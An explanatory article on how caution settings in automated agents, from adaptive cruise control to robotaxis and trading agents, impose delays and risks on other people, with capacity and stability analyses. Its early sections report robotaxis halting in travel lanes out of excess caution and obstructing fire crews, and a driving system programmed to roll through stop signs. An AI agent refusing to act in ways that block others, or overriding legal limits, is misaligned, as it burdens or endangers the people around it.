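# How safety margins in one AI agent shift costs onto the surrounding system

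## What a safety margin is and who pays for it

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) uses only a car's own sensors to keep it a set number of seconds behind the vehicle ahead, and the driver chooses the gap with a button. Kia's owner's manual page *Setting vehicle distance* lists four gaps at 90 km/h, from 25 to 52.5 metres, or about 1.0 to 2.1 seconds. If the truck in front brakes hard, the longest setting gives the car about a second more to respond than the shortest, which makes a crash less likely. The longer gap doesn't affect other drivers on an empty road, but on a full road it takes up space another car could have used, and everyone queueing behind gets home a little later.

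The gap is a safety margin, meaning the extra distance, time, checking or unused capacity that an agent keeps to make harm less likely. The button controls a caution setting, an adjustable rule that sets the size of the margin. Throughput is the number of vehicles, trades or tasks that a system completes per unit of time, and capacity is the highest throughput it can sustain. An external cost is a cost of an agent's choice that falls on someone other than the agent's owner or operator. The delay to the drivers behind is an external cost, but the second or so that the commuter loses is not, because the commuter owns the car.

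Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Diagrams of Commercial Adaptive Cruise Control*, compared 17 car models from eight manufacturers. They found that the shortest following-distance setting implied a lane capacity above 3,500 vehicles per hour, while the longest often implied a much lower capacity than human drivers achieve.

An agent here is any automated system that chooses actions for an owner or operator, from a cruise controller to a language model that runs code. Many agents are simple. Li and colleagues describe a conventional cruise controller as having two parts: a spacing policy that fixes the gap in steady traffic, and an acceleration function that governs how the car reacts once it has drifted from that gap. Neither part has to learn anything or include a term for the drivers behind. Other controllers are learned, such as neural networks trained on examples of human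 driving, and these may have no explicit rule for the steady gap. A car with a learned controller still keeps some distance, and it delays the drivers behind as much as a car programmed to keep the same gap.

### Two situations with the same payoffs

Caution is sometimes selfish, as the commuter's long gap appears to be. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) discusses robotaxis that stop in a traffic lane because their software cannot work out what to do next. Such a vehicle is "acting in a narrowly safe way by not crashing into things", while other road users bear the consequences. Emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Nobody definitively showed that any of these cases injured a person, but they took crews' time and attention away from emergencies.

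Koopman and Widen argue that part of the problem is how engineers define harm. ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, counts only physical injury to people as harm and only malfunctioning behaviour as a source of hazards. A robotaxi that stops exactly as designed has not malfunctioned, so the standard does not treat the stop as a hazard, even if it blocks a fire engine. Koopman and Widen would widen the definition of loss to include costs to society, and would impose some duties as fixed constraints. For example, a robotaxi might have to leave the travel lanes whenever a fire engine with its siren on is near, whatever collision risk its software estimates.

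Other margins work the opposite way. One manufacturer programmed its driving automation to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, which is against traffic law, and a recall followed. A full stop delays the people in the car by a few seconds, but much of the protection goes to others, such as a pedestrian whom the sensors have missed. If owners decide for themselves how careful to be, robotaxis will stop too readily and cars like these will not be careful enough at stop signs.

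One payoff table covers both. Two agents each have a considerate choice and a selfish one. The selfish choice raises the chooser's payoff by 1 and lowers the other agent's by 2. Each cell lists the first agent's payoff first.

| | Second agent considerate | Second agent selfish |
|---|---|---|
| First agent considerate | 0, 0 | −2, +1 |
| First agent selfish | +1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If the second agent is considerate, the first gets 1 from the selfish choice and 0 from the considerate one. If the second agent is selfish, the first gets −1 from the selfish choice and −2 from the considerate one. Either way, the first agent does better by 1 if it is selfish. The second agent faces the same payoffs, so both choose selfishly and end at −1, although each would have got 0 if both had been considerate.

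This is the prisoner's dilemma. LessWrong's *prisoners dilemma* uses the same numbers in years of prison, where a prisoner who betrays the other takes one year off his own sentence and adds two to the other's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) writes the general condition as T > R > P > S, which here is 1 > 0 > −1 > −2. An agent gets T if only it is selfish, R if both are considerate, P if both are selfish, and S if only it is considerate.

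The selfish choice for the robotaxi is the wide margin, because stopping completely protects the operator and blocks the street, while for the car at the stop sign it is the narrow margin. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) explains why the payoffs alone are not enough to distinguish these cases. He calls the effect of a choice on other people's payoffs the externality and its effect on one's own payoff the internality. A prisoner's dilemma arises when one is positive and the other negative, and the externality is larger. But given two unnamed options, one can equally well describe the first as harmful or the second as helpful, until somebody names one of them as the status quo.

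Policy has to treat the two cases differently, because a rule that demands wider margins fixes the stop-sign problem but makes the robotaxi problem worse. An operator whose margin burdens other people has no private reason to shrink it, so any pressure to do so has to come from those people, through complaints or regulators. An owner who bears the burden is tempted to cut the margin from the first day.

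Giving in to that temptation is called defection, the game theory term for the selfish choice in any prisoner's dilemma. Here it means only cutting one's own safety margin for private gain while others keep theirs, which is the move from 0, 0 to +1, −2 in the table. A robotaxi operator that sets its cars to stop at the slightest doubt may be selfish, but it is not defecting in this sense.

An external cost does not by itself prove that a margin is too wide. If an agent gains g by selfishly keeping a wide margin and the other agent loses c as a result, two selfish agents each end with g − c. Both would do better by holding back when g is smaller than c, but when g is larger, both come out ahead and the caution is justified. For example, a long gap between cars that prevents a pile-up can be right even if it delays many people.

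Larger groups have the same problem, but Schelling shows that some of the agents can gain by cooperating even if the rest never join. Suppose there are 101 agents, and each selfish choice still gains the agent 1 and takes a total of 2 from the others, spread evenly. If all are selfish, each gets −1. At least 52 agents must be considerate before they do better than that. With exactly 52, each considerate agent gets −0.98, and each of the 49 selfish agents gets +0.04. So an agreement among just over half the agents can benefit those who sign, though each of them would do better by leaving. This assumes that an agent does better by being selfish whatever the others do, which isn't true in the game of chicken, where two agents do worst if both press ahead.

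### Why a full system makes caution expensive

The cost c depends on how busy the system is. Headway is the number of seconds between the fronts of two successive vehicles passing a point. Suppose cars on a narrow stretch of road can pass with a headway of 2 seconds, but one cautious driver keeps 3. Late in the evening a car arrives every 6 seconds, so the cautious driver already has enough room and nobody is delayed. In the rush hour a car arrives every 2 seconds, and the cautious driver delays each following car by one second until there is a break in the traffic. If 200 cars arrive before the break, they lose 200 seconds in total, while the cautious driver loses only one.

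So a setting that delays nobody at night can delay other people a good deal at eight in the morning. Drivers could change it, but Kia's system keeps the last chosen distance after a restart, so a gap picked for a wet night may still be in force on the way to work. Li and colleagues cite a field test by Schakel and colleagues of four ACC models, in which the cars kept longer gaps than human drivers did in saturated traffic at 60 to 100 km/h, where road space is scarce.

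### One cautious agent, or all of them at once

Caution in a single agent causes little disruption partly because the other agents carry on and compensate for it. Traffic can usually steer round one stopped robotaxi, and when one trading program withdraws, another can take the trade. If all the agents turn cautious for the same reason, none is left to compensate.

The average number of agents that stop doesn't show whether they stop independently or together. Suppose 1,000 vehicles each have a 1% chance of stopping in a given hour. If the causes are independent, about 10 stop, and more than 20 would be very unusual. If they share one cause, all 1,000 stop in one hour out of 100, on average, and none stop in the other 99. The average is 10 per hour in both cases. More generally, if p is each agent's chance of stopping, n is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between any two of them,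 the variance of the fraction that stops is p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]. Adding agents shrinks the second term in the brackets towards zero but doesn't change ρ.

Koopman and Widen describe a mass stranding of robotaxis that people attributed to a mobile phone network overloaded by a concert crowd. The concert was nearby, but not on the street where the cars got stuck. Each car may have had a sensible reason to stop after losing its connection, but together they blocked the road. An earthquake that took out the network would presumably do the same on a larger scale, when emergency crews most needed the streets.

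Agents that run on language models can share a less visible cause of failure, their base model. Agents with the same base model may all fail on the same input, according to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), and their agreement then looks like confirmation. Buying models from several suppliers may not help much. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of trading agents, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company. Whether this holds outside financial markets is an open question.

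Shared caution can also reinforce itself. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) models a large population of investment-advice agents that all run the same risk check on the same market data. Their combined orders move prices because the market has limited liquidity (the ability to trade quickly without moving the price much). The new prices feed into every agent's risk check, so an order that would be harmless if only one agent placed it can help trigger the next agent's order.

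Simultaneous caution sometimes helps bystanders. Schelling imagines a radio announcer who urges everyone to stay at home after a blizzard. Many do, and those who drive anyway find the roads pleasantly empty. An exaggerated warning may give a better overall result than an accurate one, at least until people learn to discount it. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports a similar effect. AI agents that received the same warning avoided the road that had been less crowded, despite long journeys on the other one. In one mixed group with a high share of agents, journeys averaged 44 minutes for people and 80 for agents. The burden of the agents' caution fell mostly on the agents themselves, or on whoever had sent them. Costs were lower when only a minority of the agents were warned than when all of them were.

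### Who decides how careful to be

Someone has to choose how much time an agent spends being careful. Cooper and Levy (2022), in *Fast or Accurate?*, trace that choice to a basic property of distributed systems, which are groups of separate computers that exchange data. In an autonomous vehicle, which is one such system, one camera may detect a pedestrian before another does. Reconciling the two views takes time, during which the car keeps moving, so engineers have to decide how much certainty is enough. Social media sites favour speed and accept an occasional comment out of order, while cash machines make customers wait so that the balance is right.

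How long a car should spend checking what it sees depends on its surroundings. On an empty country road, it may be safer to take longer to work out whether a distant shape is a pedestrian, but on a busy street, an extra half-second of checking could be catastrophic for someone who steps off the kerb. Cooper and Levy therefore call the trade-off "a movable dial dependent on context".

Their main example is the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its sensors gave conflicting information, and for more than six seconds the software failed to determine whether a person was in the vehicle's path. Several other things went wrong, including that the backup driver was not paying attention. But no other cars were on the road, so slowing down while the software resolved the conflict would probably have been safe and would have delayed nobody outside the car.

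Cooper and Levy object to letting manufacturers set the trade-off as a technical detail, because that takes a decision about public safety out of public debate. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator's strongest power is to order a recall afterwards. Cooper and Levy want computer scientists to build tools that make the trade-off visible, so that regulators could set standards in advance and, after a crash, tell a badly chosen trade-off from an ordinary software bug. They decline to say how the trade-off should be set. Their driving examples mostly concern passengers and pedestrians, and a regulator who could see the trade-off perfectly would still have to decide how much the delay to everyone else should count.

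Safety margins are hard for outsiders to see. Manufacturers often keep their cruise controllers' designs secret, which is one reason Li and colleagues worked from the recorded positions and speeds of moving cars. They could do this because a cruise controller holds a steady gap that an outsider can measure. An outsider has much less to measure when an agent becomes cautious only when it is unsure.

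## Following distance in adaptive cruise control

The gap that each car keeps limits how many cars a lane can carry. At 90 km/h, or 25 metres per second, the shortest setting in Kia's manual leaves 25 metres to the car ahead. A car 5 metres long therefore takes up 30 metres of lane, so one car passes a given point every 1.2 seconds, or 3,000 an hour. The longest setting leaves 52.5 metres, so a car passes every 2.3 seconds, or about 1,565 an hour. If every driver in a full lane switched from the shortest setting to the longest, the lane would lose almost half its capacity.

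To compare cars at other speeds, traffic engineers split the spacing into a part that grows with speed and a part that doesn't:

spacing = u × τ + δ

Here u is the speed and spacing runs from the front of one car to the front of the next. The standstill spacing δ is what remains when traffic stops, including the length of the car itself. The time per vehicle, τ, is the number of seconds of travel that each car adds on top of that. Dividing the spacing by the speed gives the headway, τ + δ/u, and capacity is one car per headway:

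capacity = u / (u × τ + δ)

With u in metres per second, the result is in cars per second, and multiplying by 3,600 gives cars per hour. δ makes up a smaller share of the headway as speed rises, so the same cruise controller allows a higher capacity on a fast road than on a slow one.

### Measured gaps in 17 car models

Li and colleagues estimated τ and δ from cars on roads and test tracks. In most of the experiments, a lead driver held a steady speed, slowed down, sped up again and settled, while one or more cars followed on adaptive cruise control. Satellite positioning and other instruments recorded each car's position. The analysis used only steady following, defined as stretches of at least 10 seconds in which neither car's speed varied by more than 0.45 metres per second, the spacing varied by no more than a metre and the road was not steep. Each stretch gave an average speed and an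 average spacing. The researchers fitted a straight line of spacing against speed, using at least three different speed levels, and took its slope as τ and its intercept as δ. The lines fitted well, and three quarters of them explained more than 80% of the variation in spacing.

Switching the engine to sport mode made no detectable difference to spacing in the two models that offered it. A longer distance setting increased τ in all 16 systems with enough data for a comparison. In System H, an electric saloon from an unnamed maker, τ rose from 0.60 to 1.84 seconds. The capacities below are for 105 km/h, or 29.17 metres per second.

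| Car and setting | τ (seconds) | δ (metres) | Headway (seconds) | Capacity (vehicles per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System H, shortest | 0.60 | 11.78 | 1.00 | 3,593 |
| Average human driver | – | – | about 1.76 | about 2,050 |
| System H, longest | 1.84 | 9.85 | 2.18 | 1,653 |
| System C, longest | 2.25 | 10.36 | 2.61 | 1,380 |
| Tesla Model S, longest | 2.39 | 9.63 | 2.72 | 1,323 |

The human figure comes from two comparisons by Li and colleagues, who put system H's capacity 75% above the human average on its shortest setting and 20% below it on its longest. These comparisons imply human averages of 2,053 and 2,066. Li and colleagues also describe the three lowest capacities, 1,323 to 1,387, as about 15% below the human average, which cannot be right if the figures for system H are correct. Against an average of 2,050 to 2,070, those three capacities are 32% to 36% lower.

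The Model S figure is the least reliable in the table, because the car was tested only at 7 to 16 metres per second and the capacity is for a speed almost twice as high as any tested. But system C, a hybrid hatchback, was tested at 15 to 33 metres per second, so the shortfall of a third does not depend on the Model S figure.

The high figure, 3,593 cars an hour for a lane of system H cars, needs more caution because nobody has observed that flow. Li and colleagues measured the gaps between cars and calculated the throughput from them. Their capacities all assume steady traffic, and they warn that a real lane may carry less if the cars amplify each other's speed changes.

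Very short gaps may also increase the risk for drivers behind. When a car brakes, each follower makes the same change about τ seconds later and δ metres further back, so the slowdown travels backwards along the road at a speed of δ/τ. This speed is typically 10 to 20 km/h in human traffic. For system G on its shortest setting, it is 104 km/h, so the slowdown covers 500 metres in 17 seconds instead of at least 90. A human driver at the back of a line of such cars therefore has much less time to notice that traffic ahead has slowed. Li and colleagues call this a possible safety hazard, though they did not measure crashes.

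Even on its shortest following-distance setting, System X stopped with an average spacing of 9.86 metres, compared with about 7 metres for human drivers. A queue of these cars would be about 40% longer, and might block a junction that a queue of human drivers would leave clear.

### One car in five on the longest setting

The delay from a long gap depends on how many cars keep one and on how full the road is. Take a single lane at 105 km/h where human drivers keep an average headway of 1.756 seconds, which gives a capacity of 2,050. Now replace one driver in five with a system H car on its longest setting, which keeps 2.178 seconds. The average headway becomes

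0.8 × 1.756 + 0.2 × 2.178 = 1.840 seconds

and capacity falls to 1,956 vehicles an hour.

Suppose 2,000 cars arrive during a busy hour. A lane of human drivers could carry them all, but now 44 more arrive than get through. The queue grows steadily to 44 cars over the hour and averages 22, so drivers lose 22 vehicle-hours. The last car to arrive waits about 80 seconds. If arrivals then fall to 1,500 an hour, the queue takes another six minutes to clear and adds about two vehicle-hours. These figures are probably low, because flow on real roads often drops once a queue has formed.

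| Share of cars on the longest setting | Capacity (vehicles per hour) | Queue after one hour | Delay in that hour (vehicle-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,050 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 2,002 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 1,956 | 44 | 22 |
| 40% | 1,870 | 130 | 65 |
| 100% | 1,653 | 347 | 174 |

When cautious cars make up no more than about 10% of traffic, they don't delay anyone behind them for long, because they use only the lane's spare capacity. Above that share, the delay grows faster than the share does, tripling as the share goes from 20% to 40%.

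By the same numbers, one additional cautious car adds 0.42 seconds to the delay of every car that arrives behind it before the queue clears, because its headway is that much longer than a human driver's. If it passes at the start of the busy hour, about 2,000 drivers lose a combined 14 minutes. If it passes halfway through the hour, the combined loss is about 7 minutes.

The example assumes that each car keeps the same gap whatever kind of car is ahead. This is one of two capacity models in *Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2018). Under this model, capacity depends on the share of automated cars but not on their order. In the other model, an automated car follows closely only behind another automated car, and keeps the same gap as a human driver otherwise. If a share α of the cars is automated and they arrive in random order, only a share α² of all cars keeps the short gap,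 because both the car and the one ahead must be automated.

The choice of model matters a lot when few cars are automated. Suppose 20% of cars use system H on its shortest setting. If they follow every vehicle closely, capacity rises from 2,050 to about 2,240. If they follow closely only behind each other, 4% of all cars keep the short gap and capacity reaches about 2,090. The first model fits ordinary adaptive cruise control, which holds the chosen gap behind any vehicle, and the second fits cars that need radio data from the vehicle ahead.

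Both models leave out the reactions of other drivers, who may see a long gap as a place to change lanes. In a test cited by Li and colleagues, Knoop and colleagues drove seven cars on adaptive cruise control for 500 km on public roads, and other drivers cut in between them even on the shortest setting. The driver who cuts in gains a place, but the car behind drops back to restore its set distance, so the extra space is filled only briefly.

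### Crashes also take up road space

In the capacity formula, a shorter gap τ always raises throughput, because the formula leaves out the crashes that may follow. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) include crashes in *On the robotic uncertainty of fully autonomous traffic*. Their measure, collision-inclusive capacity, is a lane's long-run average throughput, counting the time when a crash has stopped traffic. They model a single lane in which every car is automated and aims for the same speed v and headway h.

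Even an automated car does not hold its distance exactly. Its sensors misjudge the position and speed of the car ahead, and its motor and brakes don't carry out commands perfectly. The model therefore lets the front-to-front distance vary around its target, v × h, in a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with variance v²hσ², where σ measures how imprecise the car is. A crash happens when the distance falls below the length of a car, l. The probability of that for one pair of cars in one time step is

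p = Φ((l − vh) / (vσ√h))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

A stretch of road of length L holds L/(vh) cars, so the chance of a crash somewhere on it in one time step is P = pL/(vh). If a time step lasts Δ seconds, traffic flows for an average of Δ/P seconds between crashes and then stands still for the clearance time T. While it flows, the lane carries 1/h cars per second. Multiplying that by the fraction of time it flows gives

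collision-inclusive capacity = 1 / (h + T × L × p / (v × Δ))

A longer headway raises the first term in the denominator and lowers the second. The second term dominates at short headways because p grows by orders of magnitude as the cars get closer. When headways are long, p is nearly zero and the expression is approximately the ordinary capacity, 1/h. Throughput therefore peaks at a headway between the shortest and the longest.

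Li, Sun and colleagues use a 5 km stretch, cars 5 metres long, time steps of 0.1 seconds and a clearance time that rises from 30 minutes at very low speed to 60 minutes at 120 km/h. They prove that the best achievable throughput rises with speed, so the overall peak lies at the highest speed allowed. The headway at the peak depends heavily on σ, for which they state a value of 0.05. Taken literally, that puts the peak at a headway of about 0.3 seconds at 120 km/h, with the front of each car less than 11 metres behind the front of the next. This does not fit their description of the results, in which differences in speed matter mainly at headways of 2 to 3 seconds. If 0.05 is the value of σ² instead, the formula gives results that do fit, and the peak at 120 km/h comes at about 1.8 seconds and 1,890 vehicles an hour:

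| Headway (seconds) | Capacity ignoring crashes (vehicles per hour) | Collision-inclusive capacity (vehicles per hour) | Average flowing time between crashes on 5 km of lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2,400 | 965 | 40 minutes |
| 1.8 | 2,000 | 1,892 | 18 hours |
| 2.3 | 1,565 | 1,565 | 5 months |
| 3.0 | 1,200 | 1,200 | centuries |

Whether a wider margin helps or burdens other people can depend on how wide the margin already is. A car that lengthens its gap below the peak helps the drivers behind it, because the crash it avoids would have held them up for an hour, but lengthening the gap above the peak slows them down on balance.

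The peak is still a poor target for a safety setting. It allows a crash about every 18 hours of flowing traffic on 5 km of a single lane, because the formula includes the road time lost to a crash but not the injuries. Lengthening the headway from 1.8 to 2.3 seconds cuts throughput by 17% and reduces crashes to one every five months, which most road authorities would presumably accept. Li, Sun and colleagues address this by capping p. The cars can still use the headway that maximises throughput if the cap is one in 100 million per time step, but they need a longer one if it is one in 10 billion.

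If σ² fell by half, the peak would move to a headway of about 1.1 seconds and throughput would rise to about 3,200 vehicles an hour, so a maker that improves its sensors can offer shorter gaps at the same crash risk. A car that shortens its gap without better sensors takes up less road but exposes the people around it to more risk.

The shape of the curve is more believable than the numbers. At the peak, a crash requires the distance to fall 5.5 standard deviations below its target, which happens about once in 50 million time steps. Li, Sun and colleagues support the bell-shaped distribution of distances with simulations and recordings of Waymo's automated cars following a vehicle at a steady speed of about 20 metres per second. On their measure of fit, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than a flat line, the simulations scored below 0.06 and the Waymo data 0.23. Neither comparison can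 show how often such extreme deviations occur. The model also draws a new, independent distance every tenth of a second, whereas a real gap closes gradually and gives the car time to brake.

On a quiet road, minimising crash risk is a better goal than maximising throughput. Li, Sun and colleagues also calculate which headway minimises crash risk while still meeting traffic demand. At any given speed, it is the longest headway that meets that demand, which is about 2.4 seconds for 1,500 cars an hour and could be much longer at night. A caution setting built on this rule would widen the gap as traffic thins and narrow it as traffic builds, down to a safe minimum, but Kia's system does not adjust the gap in this way.

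### Gaps in real traffic

Actual delays depend on which settings drivers use, and the capacity table covers only the extremes. According to Li and colleagues, the extra spacing with adaptive cruise control in the field test by Schakel and colleagues was an average over all drivers and all speeds from 60 to 100 km/h. It therefore suggests a loss of capacity but doesn't show how large the loss is at any one speed. In an earlier trial with 20 Volkswagen Passats in public traffic, average headways also rose when drivers switched the system on, although the headways varied less.

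These results are compatible with the very short gaps of system H. The drivers may have preferred longer settings, or their cars may not have offered such short ones. The Passat trial dates from 2007 or earlier, while the oldest car in the capacity table's source is from 2015. Both field tests suggest that the system hinders traffic in practice, but neither measured how many vehicles an hour a road carried with and without it.

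There is less evidence on robotaxis. Li, Sun and colleagues write that companies testing automated cars usually make them drive slower and keep longer distances than the surrounding traffic, which turns them into moving bottlenecks. In their own analysis of Waymo's cars, they combined recordings with different default distances by rescaling the distances to an average of zero and a variance of one. This preserves the shape of the fluctuations but removes their size and the length of the gap. The 2025 results therefore do not show whether a Waymo car follows further back than a person would, and they do not provide a measured value for σ.

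Results for roads shared by cautious automated cars and human drivers come largely from simulation. *Traffic Flow Analysis in Mixed Environments with Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles* simulates the Harbour Toll Road in Jakarta, raising the share of cautious automated cars from zero to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. At low shares, delays, congestion and emissions were higher than with human drivers alone. Above 90%, speeds and throughput were substantially higher and queues were shorter.

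The capacity formula reproduces the losses at low shares of automated cars but not the recovery at high shares. If a cautious car keeps a longer gap than a person, each additional one lowers capacity, whether it joins 5% or 95% of the traffic, so the recovery must come from something the formula omits. It may come from reduced friction between human and automated driving styles. The Jakarta study attributes part of the early losses to this friction, which would fade as human drivers disappear. Another possibility is that the simulated cars, though cautious in other ways, keep gaps no longer than those of the drivers they replace. Neither explanation can be checked on a public road yet, because none has a 90% share of automated cars. Until one does, the people who still drive themselves would bear much of the delay.

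## Larger gaps that smooth stop-and-go traffic

A long gap takes up road space, but it can also keep a small slowdown from growing into a jam. When a car brakes lightly, the car behind reacts a moment later. By then it is too close, so it has to drop below the first car's speed to reopen the gap. The next car meets a sharper slowdown and brakes harder, and a car a dozen places back may have to stop. This is called a stop-and-go wave, or phantom jam, and it can start without an accident or roadworks.

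A car with more room can let its gap shrink briefly and slow down less than the car ahead did. The amplification per car is the size of a follower's speed change divided by its leader's. A line of cars has string stability if speed changes don't grow as they pass down it, which requires an amplification of at most 1. If the first car slows by 2 mph and the amplification is 0.9, the twentieth car behind it slows by about a quarter of a mile per hour. With an amplification of 1.1, the twentieth car slows by 13 mph, and with 1.2, some cars well ahead of the twentieth stop completely.

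### Seven car models that amplified braking

*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. A lead car drove at set speeds, with step changes and sudden dips, while the test car followed on adaptive cruise control. The researchers used satellite positioning data to fit a mathematical model of each controller on its shortest and longest distance settings. From these fitted models, they calculated that a line of such cars would not be string stable for any of the seven, on either setting.

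In a road test of one result, seven identical saloons with their cruise control on the shortest gap setting followed a lead car at 50 mph. When the lead car slowed by 6 mph, each follower braked harder than the one in front, and the last car slowed by 25 mph. That took it below the minimum speed for its cruise control, which disengaged and left the driver in charge.

The drop in speed grew by a factor of 25/6 over seven cars, an average factor of (25/6)^(1/7), or about 1.23, per car. If that rate held, a dip of 1 mph would be enough to bring the twentieth follower from 50 mph to a stop. The rate comes from a single test of one car model, and the last car might have slowed further if its system had stayed on. In simulations with the fitted model, the last car slowed only to about 33 mph, so the models probably understate the instability.

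The cars differed considerably. In simulations with the same initial dip, one mid-size SUV on its shortest setting had a disengagement in any line longer than four vehicles, while a hybrid hatchback had none in lines of up to 15. Human drivers also amplify slowdowns, but Gunter and colleagues did not measure by how much, so their results do not show whether these systems make traffic better or worse than human drivers do.

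### How long a gap stability requires

Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, used a simpler version of the same model, in which the car responds to two things:

acceleration = k₁ × (actual gap − desired gap) + k₂ × (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

The desired gap is a standstill distance plus τ seconds of travel. k₁ sets how strongly the car corrects its distance and k₂ how strongly it matches the leader's speed. Amplification depends on how quickly the speed ahead rises and falls, and string stability requires it to be at most 1 at every frequency. If the sensors respond instantly, that condition reduces to

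k₁τ² + 2k₂τ ≥ 2

A longer time gap τ raises the left-hand side of the condition. When a car slows down, its desired gap shrinks, so it doesn't have to recover all the distance it has lost. The longer τ is, the more the desired gap shrinks. With k₁ and k₂ both at 0.5, the condition holds when τ is at least about 1.24 seconds. In a simulation with these values, nine following cars amplified a slowdown when τ was 0.75 seconds and damped it when τ was 3.2 seconds.

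The real cars were far from stable. The saloon in the platoon test had a τ of 0.82 seconds on its shortest setting, with k₁ at 0.052 and k₂ at 0.338. At those sensitivities, it would need a τ of about 2.5 seconds to be stable, and more once its sensor delay of almost a second is included. By the capacity formula for a full lane, lengthening τ from 0.82 to 2.5 seconds would cut throughput at 105 km/h from about 2,840 vehicles an hour to about 1,230, compared with around 2,050 for human drivers.

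The saloon's longest setting gave it a gap of 2.05 seconds, but this was far from enough to stabilise it because its k₂ was only half as high on that setting. All seven models had a lower fitted k₂ on the longest setting than on the shortest. In simulation, slowdowns still grew more slowly on the longest setting for most of the cars, and at about the same rate for two of them. So a driver who picks the longest gap usually helps the cars behind, but less than if k₂ stayed the same as the gap increased.

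The instability can also be removed at shorter gaps. At a gap of one second, the condition holds if k₂ is close to 1, about three times the highest value fitted to any of the seven cars. Sensor delay would again raise the requirement, though, and the ride might be jerkier. Radio links between cars can also remove the instability.

Shi and Li (2021), in *Empirical study on car-following characteristics of commercial automated vehicles*, compared all four distance settings on two Lincoln saloons. They ran 80 two-car tests, 20 per setting, on a lightly used public road in Florida, and added tests with three cars in a line. They call part of the gap the time lag. As it increased, the amplification fell and the oscillations became slower. The car keeps this lag as room to respond smoothly. This differs from the delay caused by slow sensors, which makes a line of cars less stable.

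### One controlled car on a ring road

Not every car in a lane needs to keep a long gap if a few cars can damp the waves that other drivers create. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, using 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane circular track 260 metres round. One car could control its own speed. People drove the rest and were told to catch up whenever a gap opened. Waves formed without any outside trigger, and the researchers let each one persist for at least 45 seconds before the automated car began to smooth it.

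The smoothing car tried to drive at the average speed of the traffic. The gap ahead of it widened when the car in front sped up and narrowed when that car braked, so the smoothing car covered the same distance with less braking. In run A, a computer held a target speed that an observer had chosen. In run B, a trained human driver did much the same. In run C, the computer averaged the car's own speed over the past 38 seconds, about one lap, and drove slightly faster than that average whenever the gap exceeded 7 metres.

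| Run | Standard deviation of speed, before and during control (m/s) | Fuel use, before and during (litres per 100 km) | Throughput, before and during (vehicles per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, computer with chosen speed | 3.31 → 0.64 | 24.6 → 14.1 | 1,827 → 2,085 |
| B, trained driver | 2.36 → 1.19 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 1,828 → 2,008 |
| C, fully automatic | 3.85 → 1.74 | 29.0 → 20.9 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

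Hard braking also fell by about three quarters in runs B and C, and almost disappeared in run A. These are large effects, but each run happened once and lasted under ten minutes. The table also uses the best period of control, which lasted 55 seconds in run A.

The fuel saving is more convincing than the gain in throughput. When the driver in run B went back to ordinary driving, the waves returned and fuel use rose to 21.6 litres, almost its earlier level. But throughput stayed at 1,908 vehicles an hour, above the 1,828 before control began. That suggests part of the 10% gain came from something other than the controlled driving, perhaps drivers getting used to the track. In run A, throughput reached its highest value, 2,133, after the controller was switched off.

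The smoothing car's target speed also mattered in Run A. At 6.5 metres per second, the car slowed traffic slightly, and throughput was 1,780, a little below the uncontrolled figure. At 7.5, the waves almost vanished. At 8, the car was faster than the traffic, kept having to brake, and set off a new wave.

A ring leaves out much of what makes a motorway difficult. Nobody can change lanes, and the number of cars is fixed, so a gap in front of one car makes the others bunch up but never keeps any car off the road. The waves in the ring were also roughly ten times as dense as on real roads, at about seven per mile, according to Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026) in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*.

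### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, a group of universities tested the same idea on a public motorway. Their project, CIRCLES, put 100 modified cars into traffic on Interstate 24 in Nashville, Tennessee. According to Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES*, these cars made up about 5% of the traffic. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* describes a central program that took in live traffic data and sent each car a target speed over the mobile phone network. A controller in the car overrode the normal cruise control and used the car's own sensors to keep its distance. A car could therefore begin to slow down for a wave that its sensors had not yet detected.

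*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes a 4.2-mile stretch of road where 276 cameras on tall poles tracked almost every vehicle. That part of the project studied a single controlled car in dense rush-hour traffic and found that speed oscillations shrank behind it.

According to Vanderbilt's summary of the whole trial, the controlled cars smoothed the waves and reduced fuel use for all vehicles, but the summary doesn't give a figure. The clearest published number is a 12% to 16% cut in carbon dioxide, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the field data in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024). The corresponding figure from simulation was 35%. The project had aimed to improve energy efficiency by at least 10%, so the field result met its goal.

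However, researchers estimated that saving from the vehicles' movements instead of measuring fuel use directly. The estimate depends heavily on the accuracy of their energy models, as *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) points out. Traffic also varies from day to day, and no one can observe the same morning both with and without the 100 cars.

Ji and colleagues, several of whom worked on the trial, wrote in 2026 that the real-world potential of smoothing at scale "remains largely unquantified". They estimated it from nine weeks of weekday rush-hour data from the same road. They reconstructed each car's path from measured traffic speeds, then computed a smoother path that began and ended at the same places and times. The smoother path could never get ahead of the original or fall more than a tenth of a mile (160 metres) behind it. Passenger cars' estimated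 carbon dioxide emissions fell by an average of 9.8% to 14.1%, depending on the lane. The potential reduction for lorries was about twice as large.

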